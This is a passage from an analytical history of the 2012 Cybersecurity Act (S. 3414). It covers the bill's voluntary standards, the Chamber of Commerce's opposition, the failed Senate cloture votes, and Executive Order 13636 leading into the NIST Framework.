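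The reporting duty could have been large. The February bill had left the department to define "significant". The July bill defined it, but the definition included failed attempts that would have stolen essential data or defeated an essential control if they had succeeded. A large utility might see many of these. The Council would have had to write sensible procedures to avoid the flood of reports that Ridge had predicted.

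Owners also could not refuse to be on the list of critical cyber infrastructure, although they could challenge their inclusion. If an owner chose certification, the Council could assess that owner on reasonable suspicion of noncompliance or because of "any other risk-based factors", and the owner had to allow reasonable access.

The Chamber overstated the bill's inspection power. In a statement reported by Power Magazine, it quoted Jody Westby, the head of a cybersecurity firm, as saying the bill would "put a federal agent inside most of these businesses' data centers". The power applied only to owners that had volunteered for certification, and they could use a private assessor unless the Council had its own reasons to inspect, which could include "risk-based factors". That phrase is vague, and it might have kept a cautious company from volunteering.

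### Section 103(g) and the "short hop"

For industries that already had a federal security regulator, section 103(g) provided that the regulator "may adopt the cybersecurity practices as mandatory requirements." A regulator that had not done so one year after enactment would have had to explain why to Congress and report whether the critical cyber infrastructure it oversaw was maintaining practices good enough to deal with the identified risks.

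The clause ended with a provision that it gave agencies no authority over the security of critical cyber infrastructure beyond what they already had "under other law". Section 105 repeated this limit for the whole title but preserved regulators' freedom to require the practices where they could.

Together, these provisions gave regulators no new legal power. An agency could have made the practices mandatory only if existing law already allowed it to impose security rules on the industry. WilmerHale read the clause this way too. Broadcasting & Cable's *Rockefeller 'Baffled' by Chamber Opposition to Cybersecurity Bill* overstated the clause's effect when it reported that the bill would give agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission the authority to mandate the standards. The commission could have done so only as far as existing communications law allowed.

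But the clause would have pressed regulators to use their existing powers. An agency that did nothing would have had to explain itself to Congress, and it would have been rejecting practices its own representative on the Council had helped adopt. Rosenzweig called the reporting duty "a strong incentive" to make the practices mandatory, and thought the voluntary standards "may not even be voluntary after all".

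The pressure on regulators to make the practices mandatory would have been weaker than it looks, at least at first, because the deadlines clashed again. The Council had a year to adopt practices, and Section 103(g) required only one report from each regulator that had not made them mandatory by the end of that same year. If the Council had used all its time, almost every regulator would have reported that the practices were too new to turn into rules, and none would have been embarrassed to say so.

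Matthew Eggers, a senior director at the Chamber, made the best-known version of the charge in a blog post. He wrote that a government-driven voluntary system would be "only a short hop to a mandatory one" (quoted in Collier, *Cybersecurity Act may be derailed by Chamber of Commerce opposition*). He argued that the administration wanted mandates and that its regulators gave it enough leverage over companies to get them.

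Eggers was right about the intent. The White House had proposed stricter rules in 2011, Lieberman had openly described coercion as the next step, and Harry Reid told the Senate on July 26 that the revised bill was "not strong enough", according to the Congressional Record. The leverage is more doubtful, because it varied greatly from one industry to another:

- In electricity, the hop was fairly short, because much of the industry already had mandatory cybersecurity standards. But NERC wrote them, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could not simply have copied out the Council's practices.
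- In drinking water, it was longer. The existing law did not require repairs, so a regulator would have had to find the power to order them somewhere else.
- Where no agency had authority over an industry's security, there was nowhere to hop to. Congress would have had to pass a new law, and the sponsors had written the July bill precisely because they could not find 60 votes for a mandatory one.

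So the Chamber read section 103(g) correctly for only some regulated industries. Even in electricity, the regulator could have tightened its rules without S. 3414, though the bill would have made this easier by supplying practices the government had already approved.

James Lewis, who had defended mandates in February, told Lever that the sponsors had stripped any real protection out of the July bill, and that some politicians just wanted to pass something with "cybersecurity in the title before the election". This was the opposite of Eggers's objection, and they could not both be right about the same industry. Lewis was probably right about industries without a strong regulator, where the bill offered little beyond modest rewards.

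Rosenzweig identified another way the practices could become compulsory in effect, without any action by regulators. After an attack, a customer's lawyer could ask in court why the utility had ignored a practice that the federal government had approved. The bill protected certified owners from punitive damages but gave no protection to those that had declined to take part. It is hard to say how often courts would have accepted this argument. Still, it is a stronger objection than section 103(g) to the sponsors' claim that the program was purely voluntary, and the sponsors could have addressed it by barring courts from using the practices in this way.

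### The Chamber's campaign and the sponsors' reply

In the week of July 23, the Chamber wrote to senators urging them not to open debate on the bill. Heritage Action, a conservative pressure group, announced in *KEY VOTE* (2012) that it would count the vote on its scorecard of members of Congress. The Chamber's spokesman told Broadcasting & Cable that its main concerns included the program's mandatory nature, outside auditors, a provision on "marketplace information", and the Department of Homeland Security's control over information sharing.

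The sponsors had in fact dealt with several of the objections that the Chamber had raised to the Whitehouse-Kyl draft in June:

| The Chamber's objection in June | The July bill |
|---|---|
| Some owners must submit an outside assessment | Owners seeking certification may certify themselves instead |
| Officials may publish assessments to "name and shame" companies | Information from assessments is confidential; the Council may publicly recognize certified owners if they agree |
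| Certified owners could still face punitive damages | No punitive damages for certified owners in substantial compliance |
| Agencies would consider certificates when choosing suppliers | A study of whether they should |
| A new office in the Department of Homeland Security | A council of several departments, with the homeland security secretary as chair |
| Agencies may require the performance goals | Regulators may require the practices if existing law allows it |

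The concessions in the last two rows were only partial, and they concerned what the Chamber cared about most, which was keeping federal officials from deciding what counted as adequate security, even if compliance was optional. Under the July bill, the Council could still amend or replace an industry's proposals.

Rockefeller, Lieberman, Collins and Feinstein replied to the Chamber on July 27 in a letter printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*. They wrote that they were "baffled" because the Chamber had championed the same approach in a March 2011 white paper. The Chamber and four other organizations had written that paper, the Internet Security Alliance's *Improving our Nation's Cybersecurity through the Public-Private Partnership* (2011). The senators quoted its call for "a menu of market incentives" to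 get companies to adopt better security voluntarily.

The quotation was accurate but selective. The white paper also concluded that a strong partnership already existed and that there was "no need to create a new one", as the Internet Security Alliance reported when it released the paper. It warned against replacing the partnership with government mandates. The Chamber had therefore endorsed incentives, but not a new federal council to approve security practices. It had also been suspicious of voluntary standards before July 2012. In August 2011 it welcomed a Commerce Department plan for voluntary standards outside critical infrastructure, but warned about "regulatory creep" if Congress regulated critical infrastructure as well.

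The two sides also disagreed about the NSA. According to Martinez, a reporter for The Hill, the Chamber's letter claimed that the bill would stop the NSA and the Defense Department from receiving threat information directly from companies. The senators answered that section 707(a)(4) allowed both existing and future sharing with the NSA. That refutes the claim as the Chamber stated it, but there was a reasonable complaint behind it. The bill required a civilian agency to run the main exchange for threat information, and according to WilmerHale, its new protection from lawsuits covered sharing with an exchange but not directly with the NSA. Companies could still share with the NSA, but their lawyers might have preferred that they use an exchange. The sponsors could not easily change this arrangement, because civil liberties groups had given the bill a cautious welcome largely for its privacy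 protections.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, contradicted itself on the central question of whether the bill created new regulatory authority. In the *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414*, Ajay Banga of MasterCard wrote that the bill assigned "broad new regulatory authorities" to federal agencies. He thought it even gave such authority to the sector coordinating councils, which could only make proposals. On the same day, Gasster (2012), a vice president at the Roundtable, wrote in *Working toward effective cybersecurity*, a post announcing the letter, that the bill "does not create new regulatory authorities" but did create new requirements and the potential for standards to become mandatory. Her description was accurate and would have served senators better than the one in the letter.

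Banga also predicted "static, prescriptive regulations", and Rosenzweig went further, predicting that investment in new security products "will cease" during the years it took to write the standards. The bill gave the Council one year, barred it from mandating particular products, and required it to review the practices at least every three years. Some buyers might have waited to see what the Council approved, but it is hard to believe that the whole industry would have stopped developing new products.

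Opponents had a stronger complaint about procedure. The Senate took up the new version of the bill when it was a week old, and no committee had held a hearing on it or met to amend it. After meeting the Chamber, Coons told reporters that industry groups were still "working hard to catch up" with the current language. The short timetable makes some of the misreadings on both sides more understandable.

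Eggers wrote back to the senators on July 30 that if Congress wanted companies to improve their security for the public good, it should offer "some legitimate carrots" and not use incentives as "a thinly veiled way to regulate". This was the Chamber's most useful criticism, because the incentives were small and improving them would have helped the program whatever the Chamber's motives were.

The White House had already made that difficult. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2012), published on July 26, strongly supported the bill but conceded that the infrastructure measures were "less robust than in earlier drafts". It also listed changes the administration would not support, including any substantial expansion of companies' liability protection and any reduction in the government's role in coordinating and endorsing the practices. The administration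 had a principled reason to resist expanding liability protection, since a company that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful. But that expansion was the most obvious incentive left to offer, and a smaller federal role was the Chamber's main demand.

The statement also raised the concern that the Council's structure might be unconstitutional, but the administration suggested copying the structure of other recent councils, which an amendment could have done. Lieberman was still optimistic on July 31, telling the Senate that a "chasm" between the two sides had become a "narrow ridge" and that members had filed more than 70 amendments. Collier reported that Lieberman said the same day that the biggest remaining obstacle was the Chamber of Commerce's opposition.

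## August to November 2012: two failed Senate votes

### A promising start

Harry Reid, the majority leader, moved to take up the July bill and immediately presented a cloture motion, the Congressional Record shows. The Senate then voted 84 to 11 to end debate on whether to take up the bill, according to the Record of July 26, 2012. Thirty-four Republicans voted yes, although the Chamber had urged senators not to open debate. Two Democrats, Max Baucus and Jon Tester of Montana, voted no.

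Lieberman concluded that an overwhelming majority of senators wanted to pass cybersecurity legislation. He was probably right, but they disagreed about which legislation to pass, and voting to begin debate commits a senator to very little.

Senators then began filing amendments, some of them unrelated to cybersecurity. SecurityWeek reported that Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, wanted to ban abortion in Washington, D.C., after 20 weeks of pregnancy. Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted to ban high-capacity ammunition clips. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law.

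On July 31, McConnell asked for a vote to repeal the health care law while Reid was promoting its benefits for women, and Reid refused, according to California Healthline's *Reid Rejects McConnell's Call for Reform Law Repeal Vote*. In the exchange printed in that day's Congressional Record, Reid said that contraception had nothing to do with shutting down power grids. Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, accused McConnell of making an unrelated demand to stop the bill. McConnell may have only wanted Democrats to cast an awkward vote three months before an election, but the effect on the bill was much the same.

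The two sides disagreed about how close they were to a deal. That day McConnell told reporters that cybersecurity legislation was still several weeks away, while Whitehouse called the negotiators "tantalizingly close", according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Reid Invokes Cloture As Cybersecurity Bill Prospects Dim*. Lieberman, who had started the day hopeful, later told the Senate that he was an optimist by nature but "right now I am a pessimist".

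### How Reid closed off amendments

The Senate allows only a limited number of amendments to be pending on a bill at once. Senators call the chart of available places the amendment tree. The majority leader has the right to speak first, so he can fill every place himself. Nobody else can then offer an amendment unless one opens up.

Reid did this on the evening of July 31, according to that day's Congressional Record. One of his amendments changed a deadline in the bill from 180 days to 170, and another changed 170 to 160. He proposed that the act take effect three days after enactment, then two days, then one. He also called up an amendment for the bill's sponsors and another for Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, that would have removed the section letting companies monitor and defend their networks. He filed for cloture on the bill the same evening, before the Senate had voted on any amendment.

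Reid had reason to seek cloture because it would have ruled out amendments on abortion, guns and the health law. After a successful cloture vote, Senate rules allow only germane amendments, meaning those closely tied to the bill. But the full amendment tree also blocked germane amendments unless Reid made room for them.

McConnell complained in the Congressional Record of August 2, 2012, that Reid had now filled the amendment tree and filed for cloture 65 times, compared with 40 times for the previous six majority leaders combined. He pointed out that 29 Democrats had filed 74 amendments, which were also blocked, and read out Reid's February promise of a "fair and reasonable" amendment process. Reid had counted 85 filibusters in that Congress, so each leader could cite the other's behavior as the reason for his own.

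At least one blocked amendment dealt with a central dispute. Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, was working with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on language to clarify that the bill did not change any agency's existing authority over infrastructure security. She hoped this would settle the confusion over section 103(g), the clause on making the voluntary practices mandatory. It might have reassured a few senators, but the bill already contained a similar limit, which had not reassured the Chamber.

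The parties also tried to agree on a list of amendments. According to the Congressional Record for August 2, 2012, McCain said his group had asked for 10 to 15 "placeholder" amendments on defined subjects and had been willing to support cloture in return. Lieberman said Reid would bring the bill back in September, with limited debate and a final vote, if both sides agreed on a finite list of relevant amendments. But the Republican list still had 58 entries, some unrelated to the bill. In November, Feinstein recalled that Reid had offered the Republicans ten votes on relevant amendments and that they had provided no list.

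McCain's account and Feinstein's can both be true. A placeholder reserves a vote on an amendment without revealing its text, and neither side had much reason to trust the other about text it had not seen. The Republicans may have been asking for placeholders while the Democrats were waiting for the texts.

### The appeals from the generals

Senior military leaders supported the sponsors. General Keith Alexander, who led the National Security Agency and the armed forces' Cyber Command, wrote to the Senate's leaders on July 31 urging them to pass a comprehensive bipartisan bill that week. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to support him, and Janet Napolitano sent a letter endorsing S. 3414 by name. Collins read from all three letters before the August vote. She added that Alexander had rated the country's readiness for a large cyberattack as a 3 on a scale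 of 1 to 10.

Alexander's letter contradicted the Republican alternative, McCain's SECURE IT Act, on two points. He wrote that a bill should cover both information sharing and the protection of core infrastructure, but McCain's bill left out infrastructure protection. He also supported sending companies' threat information through a civilian agency, while McCain and his allies wanted companies to be able to send it directly to defense agencies, including Alexander's own.

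Former officials had joined the appeal. Reid listed several who had served under Republican presidents and supported the bill:

- Michael Chertoff, former secretary of homeland security
- Mike McConnell, former director of national intelligence
- Michael Hayden, former director of the CIA
- Paul Wolfowitz, former deputy secretary of defense
- Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff

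Collins also cited the endorsement of an Aspen Institute group led by Chertoff and Jane Harman, a former Democratic member of the House.

These appeals changed few votes, probably because hardly anyone in the Senate doubted the threat. Mitch McConnell began his speech against cloture by agreeing that government networks, banks and defense companies were under attack. McCain said it was more important to get something done right than just to get something done. The generals knew a great deal about the attackers, but not necessarily about whether a federal council would improve a water company's security. Still, their letters made it harder for opponents to argue that information sharing alone was enough.

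### August 2: 52 to 46

The Senate voted on cloture on August 2, shortly before its summer recess. The Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012) records the result as 52 to 46, eight votes short of the 60 needed. Five Republicans voted yes: Scott Brown of Massachusetts, Dan Coats and Richard Lugar of Indiana, Collins, and Snowe. Six Democrats voted no: Baucus, Tester, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden of Oregon, Mark Pryor of Arkansas, and Reid.

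Reid supported the bill but voted no, which allowed him to move to reconsider the vote. Under Senate rules, a senator on the losing side cannot make that motion, so leaders often switch sides when they see they are about to lose. Reid entered the motion as soon as the presiding officer announced the result. The maneuver puzzled Rosenzweig, who wrote that morning that he might have misheard but thought Reid had voted no.

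With Reid counted as a supporter, the bill had 53 votes, seven short of the 60 it needed. The other five Democrats would have brought it to 58, so even a united party would have needed at least two more Republicans.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* (2012) blamed "an overwhelming majority of Senate Republicans". That description was fair, since 40 of the 47 had voted no, but the statement left out the Democrats who had also voted no. Of the 34 Republicans who had voted to take up the bill a week earlier, 29 voted against ending debate on it.

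Opponents insisted they had not killed the bill. McConnell had described a no vote as a vote to allow amendments, and Jon Kyl hoped negotiators would use August to finish their work. According to Feinstein, the staffs of three committees met many times after the vote but reached no agreement.

### Attacks between the votes

On August 15, less than two weeks after the vote, a computer virus called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and replaced the files with an image of a burning American flag. A similar attack hit RasGas, a natural gas company in Qatar. Lieberman told the Senate in November that Iran was suspected in both attacks, and that experts he trusted considered Shamoon the most destructive cyberattack ever on a private company.

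In September and October, attackers flooded the websites of at least nine large US banks with traffic, a method called a denial-of-service attack. The targets included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. Feinstein said the attacks lasted five weeks, disrupting each bank for a day or two before moving to the next. Lieberman and Collins again mentioned reports of Iranian involvement.

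The sponsors treated these attacks as proof that the Senate had been wrong in August. The attacks were good evidence that somebody was willing to seriously damage private companies, not just steal their secrets, but they were weaker evidence for the bill itself. Shamoon erased office computers holding documents and email, and Lieberman acknowledged that Aramco had contained the damage. The bank attacks blocked customers from their accounts but, as Feinstein acknowledged, did not destroy the banking system. Neither Shamoon nor the bank attacks clearly reached the bill's threshold of mass casualties or catastrophic economic damage. Banking was also among the most heavily regulated industries, so the attacks on it did not show what happens in an industry without rules.

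### November 14: 51 to 47

Reid brought the bill back after the November election, in the short session before the new Congress. The Senate debated it for about an hour. Lieberman warned that if senators failed to act, Obama would issue an executive order, which was already circulating in draft. He and Kay Bailey Hutchison, the Texas Republican who had helped write SECURE IT, pointed out that an order could not give companies the legal protection they wanted.

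The Chamber sent another letter that day. It still wanted a bill focused on information sharing, complained that nobody had estimated the cost of S. 3414, and warned that it might count the vote on its annual scorecard of members of Congress.

Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, brought up the slow progress of CFATS, the Department of Homeland Security's chemical plant program. The department had spent nearly $500 million on it and, after five years, had only just begun to approve the security plans of more than 4,000 facilities. Grassley could not see why the Senate would put such an agency in charge of cybersecurity. The July bill's council only partly met this objection, because the homeland security secretary would chair it.

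The dispute over amendments appeared to be settled just before the vote. McCain said he believed the bill could move forward if the Senate debated and voted on "say, five amendments". Lieberman replied that Reid had promised to allow a finite number, fewer than 15, and that he was sure Reid would accept five. The cloture motion then failed, 51 to 47, with McCain voting no.

| | August 2 | November 14 |
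|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 47 yes, 6 no | 47 yes, 5 no, 1 absent |
| Republicans | 5 yes, 40 no, 2 absent | 4 yes, 42 no, 1 absent |
| Total | 52 yes, 46 no | 51 yes, 47 no |
| Votes short of 60 | 8 (7 counting Reid as a supporter) | 9 |

Only two senators changed their votes. Reid switched to yes because he no longer needed a procedural no, and Coats switched to no. Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat who had voted yes in August, was absent, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican who had missed the first vote, voted no. The bill had gained no new supporters after three months of negotiation, two waves of attacks and an election.

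### Did the Chamber defeat the bill?

In August Reid accused Republicans of taking "marching orders" from the Chamber and suggested that McConnell hold a conference call with it to find out what it wanted. The Chamber had campaigned hard, and opponents raised its objections in many of their speeches. In November Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, cited the lack of business support as a reason for his vote.

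But Republicans had not simply obeyed the Chamber. In July, 34 of them voted to take up the bill after the Chamber asked them not to. Many also had their own views on federal regulation. Chambliss said in August that the basic disagreement was whether the government or the private sector knew better how to protect private companies. A senator who thought the private sector knew better would often agree with the Chamber without being under its control.

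Other business groups besides the Chamber also objected to the bill. Nine financial associations, including the American Bankers Association, wrote on August 1 to oppose it in its current form, partly because they feared its practices would duplicate rules banks already followed. The National Association of Manufacturers preferred SECURE IT.

Other businesses supported the bill, and Collins named Cisco, Oracle, Symantec and an association of 1,750 defense firms. TechAmerica, a technology trade group, called the switch to voluntary practices a "vast, important improvement", but it withheld its full support and asked the sponsors to keep the exemption for commercial information technology. Businesses divided because several supporters sold technology that the bill exempted and that its practices might lead other companies to buy, while banks and manufacturers expected to be the ones following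 the practices.

Jay Rockefeller tried to find out whether the Chamber spoke for large companies. In September 2012 he wrote to the chief executives of the Fortune 500, asking about their security practices and their views of the bill's voluntary program. About 300 replied. His Commerce Committee staff summarized the answers in January 2013 and reported that many companies supported a voluntary program in which government and industry would develop good practices together. The companies worried that such a program might become mandatory, impose one method on everyone or duplicate existing rules.

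The survey is weak evidence that large companies were less hostile to the idea than the Chamber's letters implied. Rockefeller was a sponsor of the bill, and his staff chose which replies to quote and did not name the companies, so outsiders could not check whether the quotations were typical. About 200 companies did not reply. Those that did were writing to the chairman of a powerful committee, which encourages politeness, and supporting a voluntary program in principle is not the same as supporting S. 3414. Their worries were also very close to the Chamber's. The replies undercut the notion that big business was united against any federal role, but they do not show that these companies would have lobbied for the bill. The summary also came too late to affect either vote.

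### Would open amendments have saved it?

Republicans most often gave the closed amendment process as their reason, and the grievance was real. Kyl, whose draft had inspired the voluntary program, said two days were not enough for such a far-reaching bill. Coats voted yes in August but called it "despicable" that Reid had refused a limited set of amendments when the negotiators were so close.

In a statement from his office, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse blamed McConnell's pursuit of "irrelevant partisan amendments". He also thought members were closer to agreement than the August vote suggested. If he and McCain were both right about that, a more patient majority leader might have found several of the seven missing votes.

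The November vote is inconclusive evidence against this. McCain named a specific number of amendments and Lieberman accepted it, yet the bill got one fewer Republican vote than in August. Opponents could reply that they had no agreement, only a verbal assurance, minutes before the vote, about what Reid would probably do. Chambliss complained that Reid had again blocked amendments by filling the tree. But the two parties had had three months to write a list of amendments, and they probably would have done so if amendments had been the main obstacle. More likely, many Republicans disliked the bill, and Reid's tactics gave them a respectable reason to vote against it.

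### Committees, privacy and the election

Committee rivalry mattered mainly because it had produced a competing bill. Hutchison said that SECURE IT's sponsors included the senior Republicans on eight committees and subcommittees with a claim to jurisdiction over cybersecurity. Other Republicans would normally have consulted these senators, who now had their own bill to defend. They complained that no committee had met to amend S. 3414. Reid answered that five committees had held such meetings on cybersecurity legislation since 2009, but those meetings had dealt with earlier bills. Collins found it ironic that critics wanted another committee session when the sponsors had rewritten the bill to satisfy them. Chambliss admitted that going through the committees "may or may not" have solved the problem.

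The bill lost few votes directly over privacy. Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat, had worked with Franken, Wyden and four other senators, and with civil liberties groups from left and right, to strengthen the information-sharing title. The sponsors accepted most of their recommendations, and in October the head of the American Civil Liberties Union said the title "strikes the right balance". Wyden still voted no both times, as did Merkley, probably in part over privacy. With their votes and Reid's, the bill would still have had only 55 in August.

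The indirect harm may have been greater. Grassley and McCain said that the civilian exchange for threat information, and the limits on using that information in criminal cases, would rebuild the walls between agencies that the 9/11 Commission had criticized. Feinstein answered that the exchange would pass information to the military automatically and immediately, and that several senators would have refused to support a military exchange. The sponsors could not have moved toward McCain on this point without losing votes on their own side.

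The election made the August debate more hostile. In his speech defending the bill, Reid repeated an unsupported claim that Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, had paid no taxes for ten years. McConnell spoke about cybersecurity and then attacked Obama's economic record. But if the campaign had kept Republicans from supporting the bill, some should have switched to yes once it ended, and none did. Leaving office did not determine how Republicans voted either. Among those leaving the Senate, Brown, Lugar and Snowe voted yes in November, while Hutchison and Kyl voted no.

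The disagreement over federal standards explains more than any of these. Kyl and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had put their names to the draft behind the voluntary compromise, and Lieberman had thanked Roy Blunt of Missouri for helping to narrow the gap. All three Republicans voted no in August. With their votes, Reid's and those of the five dissenting Democrats, the bill would have had 61. Some of the eight besides Reid may have voted no because of the closed process, as Kyl said he did, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

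Even 61 votes would not have made the bill law, because the House had approved no infrastructure standards. A Wall Street Journal editorial that Hutchison placed in the Record gave the bill little chance in negotiations between the two chambers. Some critics evidently still saw the standards as compulsory after they were made voluntary. The editorial described the bill as government compulsion one paragraph before reporting that Lieberman had dropped the mandate.

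## 2013 to 2015: the executive order and the NIST Framework

### What a president could not grant

Just before the November 2012 vote, Lieberman told the Senate that if the bill failed, Obama could already set cybersecurity standards for all 18 sectors by executive order, and could require companies in some regulated industries to follow them. But he said Obama could not offer owners the bill's liability protection or change the laws that discouraged companies from sharing threat information. His prepared speech appears in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*.

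Lieberman thought an order might leave owners worse off in one respect, because once officials published standards for an industry, a company that ignored them would be easier to sue, and only Congress could limit those lawsuits.

The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) reached much the same view of the law. It applied a test from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. In that case Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

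- Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is then at its strongest. Congress had already let the Department of Homeland Security regulate security at chemical plants, and the Coast Guard regulate it at ports.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". An official list of the most dangerous infrastructure might belong here, although the Homeland Security Act of 2002 arguably authorized one.
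- The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then at its weakest. An order letting telephone companies monitor their networks more aggressively would have contradicted federal laws on the privacy of communications.

A president probably couldn't limit lawsuits by executive order either. The researchers thought a president would struggle to justify abolishing people's right to sue without clear permission from Congress.

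The Senate's two refusals to end debate would have been poor grounds for arguing that the whole order fell into Jackson's weakest category, because a majority of senators had voted both times to move the bill forward and the order Obama eventually signed placed no new duties on private companies.

### The order, section by section

Obama signed Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2013), on February 12, 2013. Section 12 gives agencies no power to regulate infrastructure security beyond what they had "under existing law", and this limit applies to the rest of the order.

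Section 4, on threat sharing, gave federal officials 120 days to arrange for unclassified reports that identified the company an attacker was targeting. They also had to set up a process for getting these reports to the company quickly. The Department of Homeland Security had to speed up security clearances for infrastructure companies' staff. The FBI apparently used this provision within months, to talk to banks that were under attack in the spring of 2013.

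The same section opened the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program to every critical infrastructure sector. The program had grown out of the pilot for defense contractors that Ridge had recommended as a model in 2012. Under the expanded program, the department gives threat information, some of it classified, to approved security providers, who use it to protect their customers.

All of this moved information from the government to companies. The order could do much less to get companies to share information with the government or with each other. It repeated an existing legal protection against public disclosure of what companies voluntarily gave the government, but it could not protect companies from lawsuits.

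**Section 7** told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write a cybersecurity framework within a year.

Section 8 required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a voluntary program to help owners use the framework. The Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce Departments each had 120 days to recommend incentives and identify which would need legislation. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, had to consider adding security standards to government contracts.

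Little came of the incentives. In the White House's *Strengthening Cyber Risk Management* (2015), Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that "the market offers the most effective incentives" for good security. The administration had dropped a proposed government "seal of approval" because companies said it would make them use the framework less flexibly. It had mentioned the framework in its guidance for homeland security grants, and it was discussing with state regulators whether utilities could recover their security costs through their prices.

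Cost recovery was the most promising of these ideas. The hypothetical power company described earlier would not pay $4 million a year for protection that saved its customers $9 million. If it could add the cost to their bills, everyone would be better off. But state regulators decide what most utilities may charge, so the administration could only encourage them to allow it.

Section 9 gave the Department of Homeland Security 150 days to list the infrastructure where a cyberattack could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national harm. This resembled the February bill's designation of covered critical infrastructure, except that listing brought no binding requirements. The department had to notify the listed owners confidentially, explain its reasons, let them ask for reconsideration, and update the list every year. Listed owners got priority for security clearances, and agencies had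 to report annually to the president on whether those owners were taking part in the voluntary program.

The section kept most of the exemption for technology companies, which had been heavily disputed in 2012. The department could not list commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. This exemption was somewhat narrower than the February bill's because the order did not mention services sold to businesses.

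Only Section 10 of the order might have led to mandatory standards. Agencies that regulated infrastructure security had 90 days from the framework's first draft to tell the president whether their existing rules were sufficient and whether they had clear authority to base requirements on the framework. An agency that found its rules insufficient had to propose improvements within 90 days of the final version. Two years after that version, agencies had to report on any rules that were ineffective, conflicting or too burdensome.

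The review resembled section 103(g) of the July bill, which would have made regulators explain to Congress why they had not made the voluntary practices mandatory. Under the order, regulators would answer to the president instead, which might have put more pressure on them because Obama had wanted mandatory standards in 2011. The Benton Institute's *Obama cybersecurity chief warns further regulations may be required* reported that Daniel thought new rules might be needed as a "backstop" for gaps in security.

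### What the regulators concluded

Daniel announced the results on May 22, 2014. In a White House blog post, he explained that only three agencies had needed to report:

- the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for drinking water and wastewater
- the Department of Health and Human Services, for medical devices, electronic health records and health insurance exchanges
- the Department of Homeland Security, for chemical plants and transportation

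The order could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, to carry out similar reviews, because the president cannot direct them as he directs his own departments. Daniel acknowledged that independent regulators oversee much of the country's critical infrastructure. Nextgov's *HHS, DHS and EPA Don't Need to Dole Out New Cyber Rules* (2014) noted that the White House did not say whether such regulators should write new rules for energy, finance and other critical sectors.

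The administration decided against new regulation for the industries it did cover. It concluded that existing requirements, "when complemented with strong voluntary partnerships", were capable of reducing the risks.

The agencies' own documents only modestly support this conclusion. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security responsible for pipeline and airport security, reported that it had authority to regulate cybersecurity in transportation "should the threat so warrant", but had preferred voluntary approaches since 2010. It listed pamphlets, a weekly newsletter, exercises and threat briefings. It mentioned no cybersecurity rules that pipeline companies had to follow, so it is unclear which existing requirements the voluntary partnerships were complementing.

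The Coast Guard was less sure of its powers. It wrote in its *Section 10(a) and 10(b) Report on the United States Coast Guard* that it had no clear authority to regulate cybersecurity as such. It could do so only under the maritime security laws, to prevent or respond to incidents that threatened the security of ships and ports or could seriously disrupt transportation. It promised to advise Congress on any changes in the law that might help, and meanwhile encouraged ports and shipping companies to use the framework voluntarily.

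The security news site Threatpost reported that the EPA had the power to set cybersecurity requirements for public drinking water systems. This suggests that the "short hop" from voluntary to mandatory standards, which the Chamber had warned about in 2012, was legally easier for water than the statute's requirements for assessments and emergency plans would imply. But the EPA found its current requirements sufficient and chose a voluntary partnership.

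Regulators had a reasonable case for waiting. The framework was three months old, and companies had helped write it on the understanding that it was voluntary. Making it mandatory that spring would have proved the Chamber right and discouraged companies from helping with the next version. This justified saying it was too early to judge, as the Congressional Research Service did that December, but it didn't show that existing requirements were good enough. Neither TSA nor the Coast Guard reported testing whether the companies it oversaw were secure.

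The reviews are also some evidence against the Chamber's prediction. The administration had wanted mandates, and at least two of its agencies believed they could impose them, but neither did. TSA imposed them only after the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021.

James Lewis, who had defended mandates before the Senate, still hoped that regulation would come indirectly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cybersecurity guidelines for companies are unveiled by White House* (2014), he said the real effect might come in two years, when agencies had to update their rules to take account of the framework. The two-year deadline was a weak basis for this hope, because the order required agencies to look for rules that were ineffective, conflicting or too burdensome. In February 2015 the White House described the coming review in the same terms. An agency could have found its rules ineffective and tightened them,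 but companies were more likely to complain about rules that were too demanding.

### How NIST wrote the Framework

According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the major bills of the previous four years had proposed that NIST coordinate an industry-led cybersecurity framework. NIST was a good choice politically because it develops technical standards with industry and does not regulate infrastructure companies. A company could tell NIST about its security problems without worrying that the agency would later fine it for them.

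NIST asked for public comments in February 2013 and then held five workshops around the country. Hundreds of organizations took part. That summer, Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, began leaking details of the agency's surveillance, which made companies more suspicious of working with the government. NIST published a preliminary version of the framework on October 22, 2013, and the final one on February 12, 2014, exactly a year after the order.

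The order required the NIST Framework to use existing industry standards "to the fullest extent possible", avoid favoring particular technologies, and suit companies of different kinds. NIST therefore organized existing advice and left companies to decide how much of it to follow. The Framework consists of a core, tiers and profiles.

The **core** is a list of security results, grouped under five functions:

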